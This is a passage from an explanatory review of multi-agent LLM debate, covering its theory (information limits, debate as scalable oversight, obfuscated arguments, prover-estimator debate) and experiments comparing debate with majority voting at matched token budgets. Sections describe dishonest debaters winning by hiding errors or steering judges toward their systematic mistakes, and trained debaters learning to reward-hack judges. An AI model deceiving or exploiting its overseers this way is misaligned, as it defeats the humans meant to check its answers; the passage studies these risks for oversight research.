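An agent can learn from a peer that has evidence the agent lacks, or from one that has drawn a conclusion the agent missed from evidence they both have. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for comparing debates with other uses of computing power, uses information theory to separate the two.

Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ the evidence that every agent receives, $X_1, \dots, X_K$ the evidence that only one agent receives, and $H$ the transcript of the debate. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The result is that

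$$I(Y; X_1, \dots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; I(Y; H \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0.$$

If the agents' private evidence adds no information about the answer beyond the shared evidence, the debate transcript can't add any either. The agents write their messages from the evidence they have and some randomness, and processing evidence can't create new information about the answer.

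Both agents in the treasure-chest debate had the full problem, which is enough to determine the answer, 595. A perfect reasoner would have gained nothing from the discussion, but Agent 1 had failed to work out the answer and could use its peer's calculation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi likewise notes that communication is one way for a model with limited abilities to use more computation on a problem. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a debate or a vote will do better with the same number of tokens.

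Private evidence may be useful only in combination. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and have to determine whether the sum is odd. Knowing only one or two of the bits gives no information about the answer, so the agents have to combine all three.

Agents may also fail to share what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a choice between four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each saw two of six other criteria that together favoured the right one. A single copy that saw all the criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time, but the debating group did so only 18.2% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. In just 6% of the debates, every agent mentioned both of its private criteria.

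### When correction outweighs corruption

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also describes a debate by how often it changes an answer for better or worse. Let $a$ be the probability that an exchange corrects a wrong agent and $b$ the probability that it misleads a right one. If a share $p$ of the agents is right, the expected change in accuracy is

$$\Delta p = a(1-p) - bp.$$

This is zero at

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

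The exchange raises accuracy when the share of right agents is below this threshold, because enough agents are wrong for it to correct. When the share is higher, even a low rate of corruption makes more right agents wrong than the exchange corrects, so accuracy falls.

For example, with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.75. A group that starts at an accuracy of 0.6 gains $0.3 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$ in the first round. A group that starts at 0.85 loses 0.04, even though discussion is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. In both cases, each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to 0.75.

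The martingale is the special case in which the threshold always equals the current accuracy. In the counting example, an agent that was wrong in round 1 becomes right with probability 0.54, and one that was right becomes wrong with probability 0.36. The threshold is therefore 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6, which is the starting accuracy. The two stay equal in the counting model because the rates depend on how many peers are right.

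PACE's formula instead treats $a$ and $b$ as constants. Real agents may be easier to correct when most of their peers are right, and the rates will probably differ between easy and hard sets of questions. A threshold measured on one set therefore can't reliably predict the result on another. Still, Zhu and colleagues found that debate tended to help more on datasets where the model started with lower accuracy, as the formula suggests.

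The formula describes individual agents, so accuracy per agent can rise while the final vote gets worse. Suppose five agents first answer independently, each with 60% accuracy, and debate raises each agent's accuracy to 66% but makes them all give the same answer every time. A majority vote after debate is then right 66% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a vote on their first answers.

### Three routes to a gain

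Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy:

- split evidence, where agents hold different facts that bear on the answer
- outside checking, such as a program that tests whether a proposed correction works
- less correlated errors, for instance because the agents run on different models

An outside checker can help by blocking harmful changes. In the example with rates of 0.3 and 0.1, suppose a checker accepts 90% of the changes to a right answer and only 10% of the changes to a wrong one. The rates become 0.27 and 0.01, and the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.96. The group that started at 0.85 now gains 0.03 instead of losing 0.04. The checker would also help choose among independent answers, so a fair comparison must give both methods access to it.

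The value of less correlated errors is easier to see with a formula from Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*. If every pair of agents has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ agents are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho(n-1)}$$

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are worth 1.7 votes, and even a very large group is worth no more than two. With a correlation of 0.2, five agents are worth 2.8. A mixed group may benefit from this without any discussion, and discussion can make the errors more correlated again.

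Nguyen, Gupta and Le also account for reading by assuming that each agent has a fixed number of tokens for both reading and writing. Suppose the limit is 2,000 tokens, the question and instructions take up 200, and each peer's message takes up 300. An agent then has 1,200 tokens left for its own reasoning in a group of three, but only 300 in a group of six. If a solution usually takes 400 tokens, most agents in the larger group will run out of tokens before they finish.

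The best group size therefore balances the benefit of more votes against the loss of space for each agent to reason. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics, under one limit on that space, the theory predicts a best size of about five, and with eight agents accuracy collapses. Communication is worthwhile only if peers' messages help an agent more than the extra reasoning would have. The trade-off matters much less for models with plenty of space to reason. Nguyen, Gupta and Le found that debate's disadvantage against voting nearly disappeared when they relaxed the limit.

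### One line of argument can stand for a whole tree

For two-sided debate, the theory asks how much a judge can learn from debaters who may already know the answer.

Irving and colleagues describe all possible arguments as a tree, in which each answer allows many objections, each objection allows many replies, and so on. The correct answer may depend on the entire tree, but a debate follows only one path through it. At each turn, the debater picks the reply most likely to win, so if she had a better argument, she would have used it. When her best line of argument fails, the judge therefore learns something about all the lines she didn't choose.

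The board game Go works in a similar way. A beginner can't tell which of two opening moves is better, but if two excellent players play on from there, the beginner can count the final score. How much that score reveals about the opening moves depends on the players' skill. If one of them overlooks the best reply, their game is much weaker evidence about how other lines of play would have gone.

Irving and colleagues make this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require. They replace the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask what the judge can decide with different kinds of help:

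| Help for the judge | Question the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q)$ | P |
| One agent offers evidence $x$ | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| A second agent replies with $y$ | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| The agents alternate for polynomially many turns | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots)$ | PSPACE |

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". The third row means that Alice has a statement $x$ that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

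The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer. The short proof uses the known result that every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form shown in the last row. Alice chooses the values marked $\exists$ and Bob chooses those marked $\forall$. If the statement is true, Alice can win no matter what Bob says, and if it is false, Bob can win no matter what Alice says.

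Irving and colleagues illustrate the result by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes up to 16, although there are only six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Bob can expose the error as follows:

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says that there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16.
2. Bob says that the second half is wrong. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
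3. Bob chooses 13 to 16. Alice says that there is one prime in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16.
4. Bob chooses 15 to 16, and Alice has to say that 15 is the prime.
5. The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner.

If a total is wrong, at least one of its two parts must be wrong, so Alice cannot remove the error. The judge only has to check that her numbers add up and test one number at the end. For a range of $2^{100}$ numbers, about a million trillion trillion, the debate takes 100 splits. If Alice gives the true total, Bob cannot win.

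Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is perfectly accurate on small questions. It also requires some fact the judge can eventually check. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed on heads is not useful if the judge never sees the coin.

### When truth-telling wins

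*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debates in which the judge has limited time. The model generalises an experiment by Irving and colleagues in which debaters revealed single pixels from images of digits. A world consists of many features, and the right answer to a question depends on some of them. Each debater proposes an answer and can then reveal one feature per turn, for $N$ turns. The judge updates correctly on each feature but doesn't account for the debaters having chosen which ones to show. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

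If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, the truth wins, because either debater has enough turns to reveal everything relevant. With one feature more, the result can be completely wrong. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of questions that cause trouble:

- Unfair questions need more evidence on one side. To show that ten statements are all true, an honest debater has to reveal all ten. If each statement has an even chance of being true and the debater has only five turns, the judge still puts the chance that all ten hold at 1 in 32.
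- Unstable questions depend on every last detail. If the question is whether an even number of the statements are true, a single missing one leaves the judge at 50%. With other starting beliefs, the judge may switch sides confidently after every turn.
- Stalling questions let a dishonest debater raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater has to spend a turn, or several, explaining why the problem doesn't matter.

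They also derive a practical test of whether a debate leads the judge to the truth. It probably doesn't if the judge's final belief depends heavily on who speaks last. For instance, if reversing the speaking order in an optimal debate moves the judge's belief from 0.2 to 0.8, the error can be 0.3 or more, whatever the true value is.

Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the advantages and disadvantages of a car. The judge can then add up their strengths, measured in log-odds, where 0 means an even chance. Each debater presents the strongest evidence first, and the order of speaking makes no difference. A short debate can still mislead the judge. Suppose the honest side has ten arguments worth 0.5 each and the dishonest side has two worth 1.5 each. All the evidence adds up to +2, an 88% chance that the honest side is right. After two turns each, the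 total is −2, and the judge puts that chance at 12%.

A short debate can also come close to the truth if a few features matter most. Kovařík and Carey consider a case where each feature is half as important as the one before it and each argument reveals one binary digit. If the answer can vary by at most 1, the error is at most 1/32 after each debater has taken 25 turns.

Debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model can only reveal facts, which explains why these limits don't carry over to the prime-counting example. There, the answer depends on the status of every number in the range, but Alice had to state subtotals, and each one committed her to something Bob could challenge. Kovařík and Carey recognise this limitation of their model and expect high-level claims and commitments to be critical to making debate work.

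### Errors that neither debater can find

Bob's strategy works only if he knows which half of Alice's claim is wrong. With unlimited computing power, he always does. A real debater may be sure that an argument contains an error but unable to find it. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. She divides the possible factors into many ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false. Bob can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. To identify a false claim, he would have to factor the number, which may be practically impossible. Alice may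 not know which claims are false either.

In this case the judge could run the fast test too, but many questions have no such shortcut. On those questions, the judge sees a long argument in which Bob can't point to a wrong step. If the judge rules against Bob, Alice can win with arguments whose errors are too well hidden for him to find. If the judge believes Bob whenever he says there must be an error, honest debaters can no longer win with long but sound arguments.

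In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, which reduced the computation an honest debater needs in theory. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the honest side needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest opponent gains no advantage from exponentially more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues then designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability for each claim instead of having to pick out a false one. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

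If Alice has split the possible factors into 100 ranges, Bob might give each of her claims a 99% chance of being true, which allows for one error among the 100 claims. To show that any one estimate is wrong, Alice would have to know which range contains the factor. If she can't find it, she can't tell Bob's estimates apart from better ones, and the hidden error no longer gives her an advantage. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability, meaning that two things differ but no feasible amount of computation can detect the difference.

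According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater is guaranteed to be able to win with computing power comparable to a dishonest opponent's, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't change when the estimates it relies on are slightly off. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold is not stable if the estimate for each step could be wrong by one percentage point. It is unknown how many important real-world questions have stable arguments. The paper adds that honest debaters can still do harm, for example by revealing information they should have kept private.

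### Judges who make predictable mistakes

All of these proofs also require a judge who is reliable on the small questions at the end. Random mistakes are manageable because neither debater can plan for them, but a debater can steer the debate towards systematic mistakes, which makes them more dangerous.

Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate makes only one mistake, believing that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. Asked for the number of primes up to 100, Alice says 26 instead of 25. She then splits her totals so that the extra prime always falls in the range that contains 91. Bob correctly objects to that range every time, so the debate ends at 91, and the judge declares Alice the winner. The judge is right about the other 99 numbers but still accepts a false total, and Alice can win the same way in any debate whose range includes 91.

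Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a diverse jury could reduce the risk, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. One judge may think that 91 is prime, while another knows it isn't but makes a different mistake. If most of the jury makes neither mistake, a majority vote will get both cases right. Several copies of one model offer less protection because they probably share its errors.

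Training increases the danger because a debater that wins by exploiting the judge's mistakes will learn to do so more often. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that this will happen with current models unless developers restrict the debaters. Limits of 150 words or fewer prevented it in the paper's experiments, but they also leave an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error.

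## Accuracy experiments: debate against one answer, a vote and an equal budget

The counting model predicts that an exchange leaves the average agent no more accurate, but it does not include the agents' reasons. Only experiments can show whether those reasons make real agents more accurate, and the early results favoured debate. In 2023, Du and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT debate for two rounds. They compared the outcome with a single answer and with reflection, in which one agent criticises and revises its own answer. On some tasks they also compared it with a majority vote.

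| Task | Single answer | Reflection | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | 68.3% | – | 73.8% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 63.9% | 57.7% | – | 71.1% |

Debate beat a single answer by 7 to 15 points. Its lead over the vote was 12.8 points in arithmetic but only 4 points in grade-school mathematics, where the two results have error margins of 3.5 and 3.9 points. The vote also used only three answers, while the debate produced six replies and every agent read those of its peers. A vote would have been easy to run on MMLU because its questions are multiple-choice, but Du and colleagues didn't report one.

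### What a fair comparison has to match

A debate produces more answers than a single agent does, uses more tokens and lets the agents exchange answers. If debate is more accurate than a single answer, any of these differences could be the reason. A majority vote also uses several answers, so comparing debate with a vote comes closer to isolating the effect of the exchange.

The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested GPT-4o-mini on MMLU. A single answer scored 65.3% when the prompt contained only the question, and 80.7% when it added "Let's think step by step". Debate by Du and colleagues' procedure scored 74.7%, about 9 points above the single answer without that instruction and 6 points below the one with it. The second comparison isn't fair either, because the debating agents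 didn't get the instruction, which Zhang and colleagues found improved debate too.

For such comparisons, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes crediting debate with a gain only if it beats a method that used at least as much of the relevant resource, and ruling out a gain if a method that used no more of that resource did at least as well.

To apply this rule to tokens, one has to convert a debate into a number of independent answers. Suppose that one answer costs $c$ tokens for the prompt and $\ell$ tokens for the reply. A debate among $K$ agents over $T$ rounds contains $KT$ replies, each costing $c + \ell$. From round 2 onwards, each agent also reads the $K-1$ replies that its peers wrote in the previous round, which adds $K(K-1)\ell$ tokens per round. The debate therefore costs

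$$KT(c + \ell) + (T-1)K(K-1)\ell$$

tokens. Dividing this by $c + \ell$ gives the number of independent answers that cost the same:

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c + \ell}.$$

Here $r$ is the reply's share of the tokens in one answer. If the prompt and the reply are equally long, $r$ is 0.5. Three agents debating for two rounds then use as many tokens as 6 + 3 = 9 single answers, and five agents debating for three rounds use as many as 15 + 20 = 35. With $r$ at 0.5, Du and colleagues' vote used a third as many tokens as their debate.

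The formula gives a low estimate because it assumes that agents see only their peers' latest replies. If every prompt repeats all the replies from earlier rounds, five agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 52.5 answers. The formula also counts tokens read and tokens written equally, although their prices can differ. If reading cost a fifth as much as writing, a debate counted as 35 answers would cost only as much as about 22.

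### Debate against a vote

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the first answers of five agents. The vote takes almost no extra computation, since any debate among those agents already generates their first answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven sets of questions was 72.1% for a single answer, 73.8% for the best of nine debate variants and 76.9% for the vote. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Comparing debate only with single answers would miss that the vote was more accurate and took less computation.

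The averages somewhat overstate the vote's advantage. Qwen's vote scored 99% on arithmetic, while the debate variant with the best average scored 76%. On the other six sets of questions, the two scored about the same, 73.4% for debate and 73.2% for the vote. Llama's vote was still about two points ahead without arithmetic. Du and colleagues had found debate's largest gain in arithmetic, so the result for one kind of task can reverse from one model to another.

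Longer debates didn't help. When each Qwen agent read all the others' responses, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds of revision to 70.5% after five.

Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine sets of questions with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, for a total of 36 combinations of model and question set. Du and colleagues' procedure was significantly better than a single step-by-step answer in 14% of the combinations and significantly worse in 42%. Liang and colleagues' debate between an affirmative and a negative side was never significantly better and was significantly worse in 78%. A majority vote usually did best on the tasks that allowed one. Adding agents or rounds rarely changed the outcome.

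Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the earlier positive results. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a single answer produced without the step-by-step instruction in 34 of 45 comparisons. The earlier results may therefore be accurate but provide little evidence about the value of discussion. One method, AgentVerse, did clearly beat the step-by-step answer on a programming test, by 85.6% to 78.0%. But AgentVerse runs the programs and shows the agents the results, an outside check that the single answer lacked.

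*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) extended the comparison to 23 open models from eleven developers, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of each model debated for three rounds, producing nine replies, and the vote used nine independent answers. The table shows the averages over all 23 models.

| Task | Single answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
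| Grade-school mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Everyday reasoning | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

The vote had a significant lead only in everyday reasoning. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the agents read one another's replies. With debate's token total, the vote could have included about 30 answers. In a separate test with ten mixed groups, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then barely changed through round 5.

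Ferreira and colleagues also gave agents personas, which lowered debate's average accuracy from 84.4% to 81.9%, even though the researchers had picked the three most different personas for each model. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy even more, so the loss doesn't seem to come from diversity. The researchers suggest that playing any role takes up capacity that a small model needs for the task. The loss was smaller for stronger models.

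Technical limits can easily distort these tests. A debate transcript grows every round and may fill a model's context window, the most text it can process at once. The model then returns an empty reply, which the scoring program counts as wrong. In one comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points, but the gap shrank to 0.1 points after they enlarged the context windows.

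A different limit had helped debate on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Some models could write only 4,096 tokens per reply, which cut off many independent answers mid-reasoning. Debating agents could still finish by building on their peers' work, and debate led by 3.2 points. With a higher token limit, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le compared debate with voting in 980 combinations of model, task, group size and context limit, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The vote was at least as accurate in 93% of them. It was significantly better in 57%, debate was significantly better in 0.5%, and the rest showed no clear difference. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics, the vote's lead shrank from 42 points with a limit of 1,200 tokens to less than one point with 6,000. Much of debate's disadvantage under the tightest limits therefore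 comes from too little context, which developers can avoid by using longer context windows. Debate is then about as accurate as the vote but uses more computation.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results for 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Some of the configurations use other kinds of teamwork instead of debate. The groups were on average 4.2 points less accurate than votes or other methods with matched resources, and they were no more accurate in 74% of the comparisons. The average deficit was 1.2 points when a study had explicitly matched a resource, such as the number of tokens a model may use for thinking.

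Five of the studies report both a single answer and a vote. The groups beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that they did not beat the vote in 53 of those. Most of those 53 wins over the single answer were small enough to be due to chance.

These nine studies are not a random sample of the literature. Six were designed to examine multi-agent systems sceptically, and Zhang and colleagues alone supply 180 of the 516 configurations. A developer therefore can't use the 4.2-point deficit to predict how a new debate method will perform. Published successes have their own bias, though. A method by Ke and colleagues was 8.9 points ahead in its developers' comparisons but 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

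### A controlled test, with irrelevant messages

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five copies debated for three rounds and answered 56.7% correctly, using 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 independent answers would use. A vote of only 16 answers scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens per question. The estimated difference is 1.5 points in the vote's favour, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points in the vote's favour to 3.5 points in debate's favour. A large advantage for debate is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

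In another version of the debate, the program replaced every peer message with one about a different question. Accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 55.0%, or by about four questions. If the agents had learned much from their peers' arguments, irrelevant messages should have lowered accuracy more.

Debate also made unanimous agreement a less reliable sign of correctness. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

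In the MMLU-Pro test, all agents had the same information. Debate did beat voting in the choice between four candidates described earlier, where each agent held different evidence. The debating group scored 18.2%, while a vote of 30 answers, each based on only part of the evidence, scored 1.0% with almost the same number of tokens.

But the vote had little chance of success, because the shared evidence favoured a wrong candidate and more answers only increased that candidate's lead. Agents that received messages about other cases scored 24.8%, about the same as random guessing. When an agent and all four of its peers favoured the wrong candidate, the agent changed its mind 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63.0% of the time when the messages were about other cases. The peers' messages seem to have kept agents on the wrong answer. A single agent that saw all the evidence did far better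 with only 777 tokens, so a single prompt is the better choice when it can hold all the evidence.

### Larger models and mixed groups

Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) report one of the audit's few results favourable to debate. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.7% on MMLU-Pro with a vote and 70.0% with debate at a similar cost. Mixture-of-agents, which uses another model call to read and combine several answers, scored 71.4%. Debate's lead over the vote is only 1.3 points, and the figures come from a graph of accuracy against cost, where costs weren't matched exactly for each question. Still, the model is much larger than those in most of the negative studies. Nguyen, Gupta and Le point out that each agent also had its own context window, so reading didn't reduce the space for reasoning as it did in their experiments.

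Debates that mix different models also look promising. Zhang and colleagues changed Du and colleagues' procedure to choose randomly between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for each reply. Average accuracy over the nine sets of questions was 76.7%, compared with 74.3% when only GPT-4o-mini debated and 69.9% when only Llama did.

This is good evidence that mixing models can improve a debate, but weaker evidence that the debate is worth running. Zhang and colleagues compared the mixed group with the two models' average accuracy when answering step by step, 72.5%. GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 77.0% this way on the same nine sets, slightly more than the mixed debate. The comparison also did not include a vote among answers from both models.

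Ferreira and colleagues tested that vote in 80 groups of three different models. Debate averaged 88.4%, and a vote among nine answers from the same models averaged 89.4%. Debate did better by 0.4 points in groups of three strong models, but worse in most groups with weaker members. In one arrangement with four models and five agents, debate beat the vote by 2.8 points on MMLU but lost by 1.3 points on grade-school mathematics.

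Combining different models improved accuracy even without debate. In 19 cases on knowledge questions, a debating group of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 points with the vote. A developer with several small models can therefore get most of the benefit by asking each one separately and counting the answers.

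A majority vote after a debate can also reject a correct answer. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different developers debated 1,754 questions. After the last round, two models outvoted the third on 39% of the questions, and the outvoted model was right in about a quarter of these cases. Choosing its answer whenever it was right would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

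He and colleagues trained a small statistical classifier to look for them. It used 22 features of each debate, such as whether the minority kept its position and whether it added new arguments. When overturning a vote changed whether the group was right, the change was a correction 81% of the time. A language model that read the debates and made its own decision did more harm than good. Debate transcripts seem to contain useful information that a vote doesn't use. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers tuned the classifier's threshold on the same predictions they used to measure its success. They also didn't test whether a vote with more answers would have corrected the same errors.

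### Hard problems

Jiang, Shahout and colleagues (2026), in *SVR-MAD*, report gains of 2.6 to 9.7 points over a vote on hard problems. Their method uses debate to find out which agent to trust:

1. Six agents answer independently, and the program gives each a provisional score based on signals such as its confidence.
2. The agent with the highest score reads the solutions of peers that disagree with it, one at a time.
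3. The program counts how often that agent keeps its answer. If it keeps the answer $r$ times and changes it $c$ times in $D$ challenges, its new score is $(r - c)/D$.
4. If the score is high enough, the group returns that agent's answer. Otherwise the program tests the agent that now has the highest score, and it falls back on a vote when the budget runs out.

Jiang and colleagues used two fairly large open models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The questions came from IMO-AnswerBench, which has olympiad-style mathematics problems, and HLE, which has expert-level academic questions.

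| Model and questions | Vote of six | Tokens | SVR-MAD | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, mathematics | 36.7% | 45,400 | 42.8% | 82,100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HLE | 13.9% | 14,100 | 21.4% | 39,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, mathematics | 31.8% | 20,200 | 41.5% | 91,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, HLE | 14.1% | 9,800 | 16.7% | 30,300 |

The vote used far fewer tokens than debate. With an equal budget, it could have used 11 to 27 answers instead of six, depending on the row, so these results don't meet the condition for crediting debate with a gain. Jiang and colleagues also left out every question on which all six agents agreed from the start. That makes sense for a method meant to settle disagreements, but the first vote is usually wrong on the remaining questions, and even the counting model predicts a gain there.

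On mathematics problems that only one of the six agents had solved, the agent that best withstood challenges was the correct one 47% to 49% of the time. Random choice would find the correct agent 17% of the time, and the best signal available before the debate was 15 to 22 percentage points less accurate than selecting the agent that way. A vote would almost never choose an answer that only one agent gave, so counting does not easily explain this result. Agents with a sound solution apparently resist objections better than agents with a flawed one, which must be true if debate is to do more than spread the most common answer.

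*Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* similarly reports that debate has limited advantages in mathematics overall but becomes more effective with harder problems and weaker models. However, Ferreira and colleagues found no gain on GPQA-Diamond, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee one.

### Debating only some questions

If debate fixes some answers and spoils others, a system could try to use it only where it helps. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, examined how much this could improve accuracy. Using Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, they compared a single answer, a vote of three and a debate between two agents with a moderator, limiting each method to 960 output tokens per question.

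Debate scored highest in only one of the four combinations of model and task. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Llama scored 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with a vote. On grade-school mathematics, the same model scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with a vote. Tight token limits may have lowered debate's scores, as each debater had only 192 tokens for its first answer, while each answer in the vote could use 320.

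Hu and colleagues then checked whether any of the three methods had answered each MuSiQue question correctly. With either model, always choosing the right method for the question would have scored about 14 points more than the best single method. Part of that gap comes from random variation between runs, not from differences between the methods. Three runs of one method would also succeed on somewhat different questions, so picking the successful run each time would raise the score too.

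A practical system has to choose between voting and debating before it knows the right answer. Hu and colleagues' simplest rule started a debate only when all three answers in the vote differed. It beat the best fixed method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 points with Ministral, differences that could be due to chance. These gains were 11% and 19% of what a perfect choice would have achieved.

The rule of debating only when all the answers differ rarely does harm. On the 74 questions where Llama's three answers all differed, debate corrected 16 wrong results and spoiled two right ones. But debate corrected 47 wrong votes overall, and in 31 of those cases at least two of the three answers had agreed, so the rule would not have sent those questions to debate. Agents that share a mistake agree with each other just as agents that are right do, so disagreement is a poor guide to which questions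 need debate.

### Open-ended work

Majority voting doesn't work for essays, reports or designs, so debate might be more useful for them. But it is also harder to compare debate fairly with several independent drafts, because there is no obvious way to combine the drafts.

Ferreira and colleagues repeated the biography task with their 23 models. Three judge models checked the claims in each biography against a reference article. Of the claims the article could confirm or contradict, 54.6% were right in a single biography and 55.6% after a debate. This gain is much smaller than the 7.8 points Du and colleagues found with ChatGPT. Nine independent biographies scored 64.6%, but this isn't directly comparable with the debate score. The researchers pooled the claims from all nine before scoring them, so one bad draft had less influence than it would in a debate with three biographies.

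*LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (2026) compared twelve ways of producing a software design. A single pass cost $0.08 and was rated acceptable. A structured debate cost $0.15 and was the best value among the group methods. The highest-rated method, also adversarial, cost $0.43. These results suggest that criticism can improve a design at a higher price, but the evaluators agreed only moderately about which methods were best (0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For $0.43, a developer could also have bought five single passes and chosen among them.

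*Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers judged AI reports on their own papers. The papers were 44 meta-analyses in economics, which combine the results of many earlier studies. Havranek and Irsova preregistered the experiment, putting their plan on record in advance. The researchers received three reports on each paper and ranked them by how useful they were for improving it, without knowing which system had written which report. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model. The other two came from debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win.

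On average, the authors ranked the single-pass report 0.66 places above the report from one debate tool (95% interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above the report from the other (95% interval 0.16 to 0.95). The second debate tool used about thirty times as many tokens. Authors who remembered the referee report from their journal usually ranked that first.

This result deserves weight because the researchers had hoped for the opposite and had committed to the test in advance, and because the single pass won without a larger budget. All reports had the same length and format, so authors couldn't simply reward the longest one. The length limit may have hurt the debate tools if their extra discussion turned up more points than a short report could hold. The experiment also covers only two tools and one kind of paper, and a report that authors find useful isn't necessarily the most accurate.

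### The models in these tests

Most of the models in the accuracy tests are one to three years older than the leading models of late 2026, and many are much smaller. Du and colleagues used the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku from July and October 2024, and Jiang and colleagues used two models from 2025. Ferreira and colleagues included newer families such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but none of these models had more than 35 billion parameters. Their largest model overall, Llama 4 Scout, has 109 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token.

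Some of these studies deliberately use small models, because a leading model may answer nearly every question in an older test correctly, which leaves little for debate to improve. Ferreira and colleagues chose weaker models so that a difference could show up, but most of these models still scored close to 100% in arithmetic.

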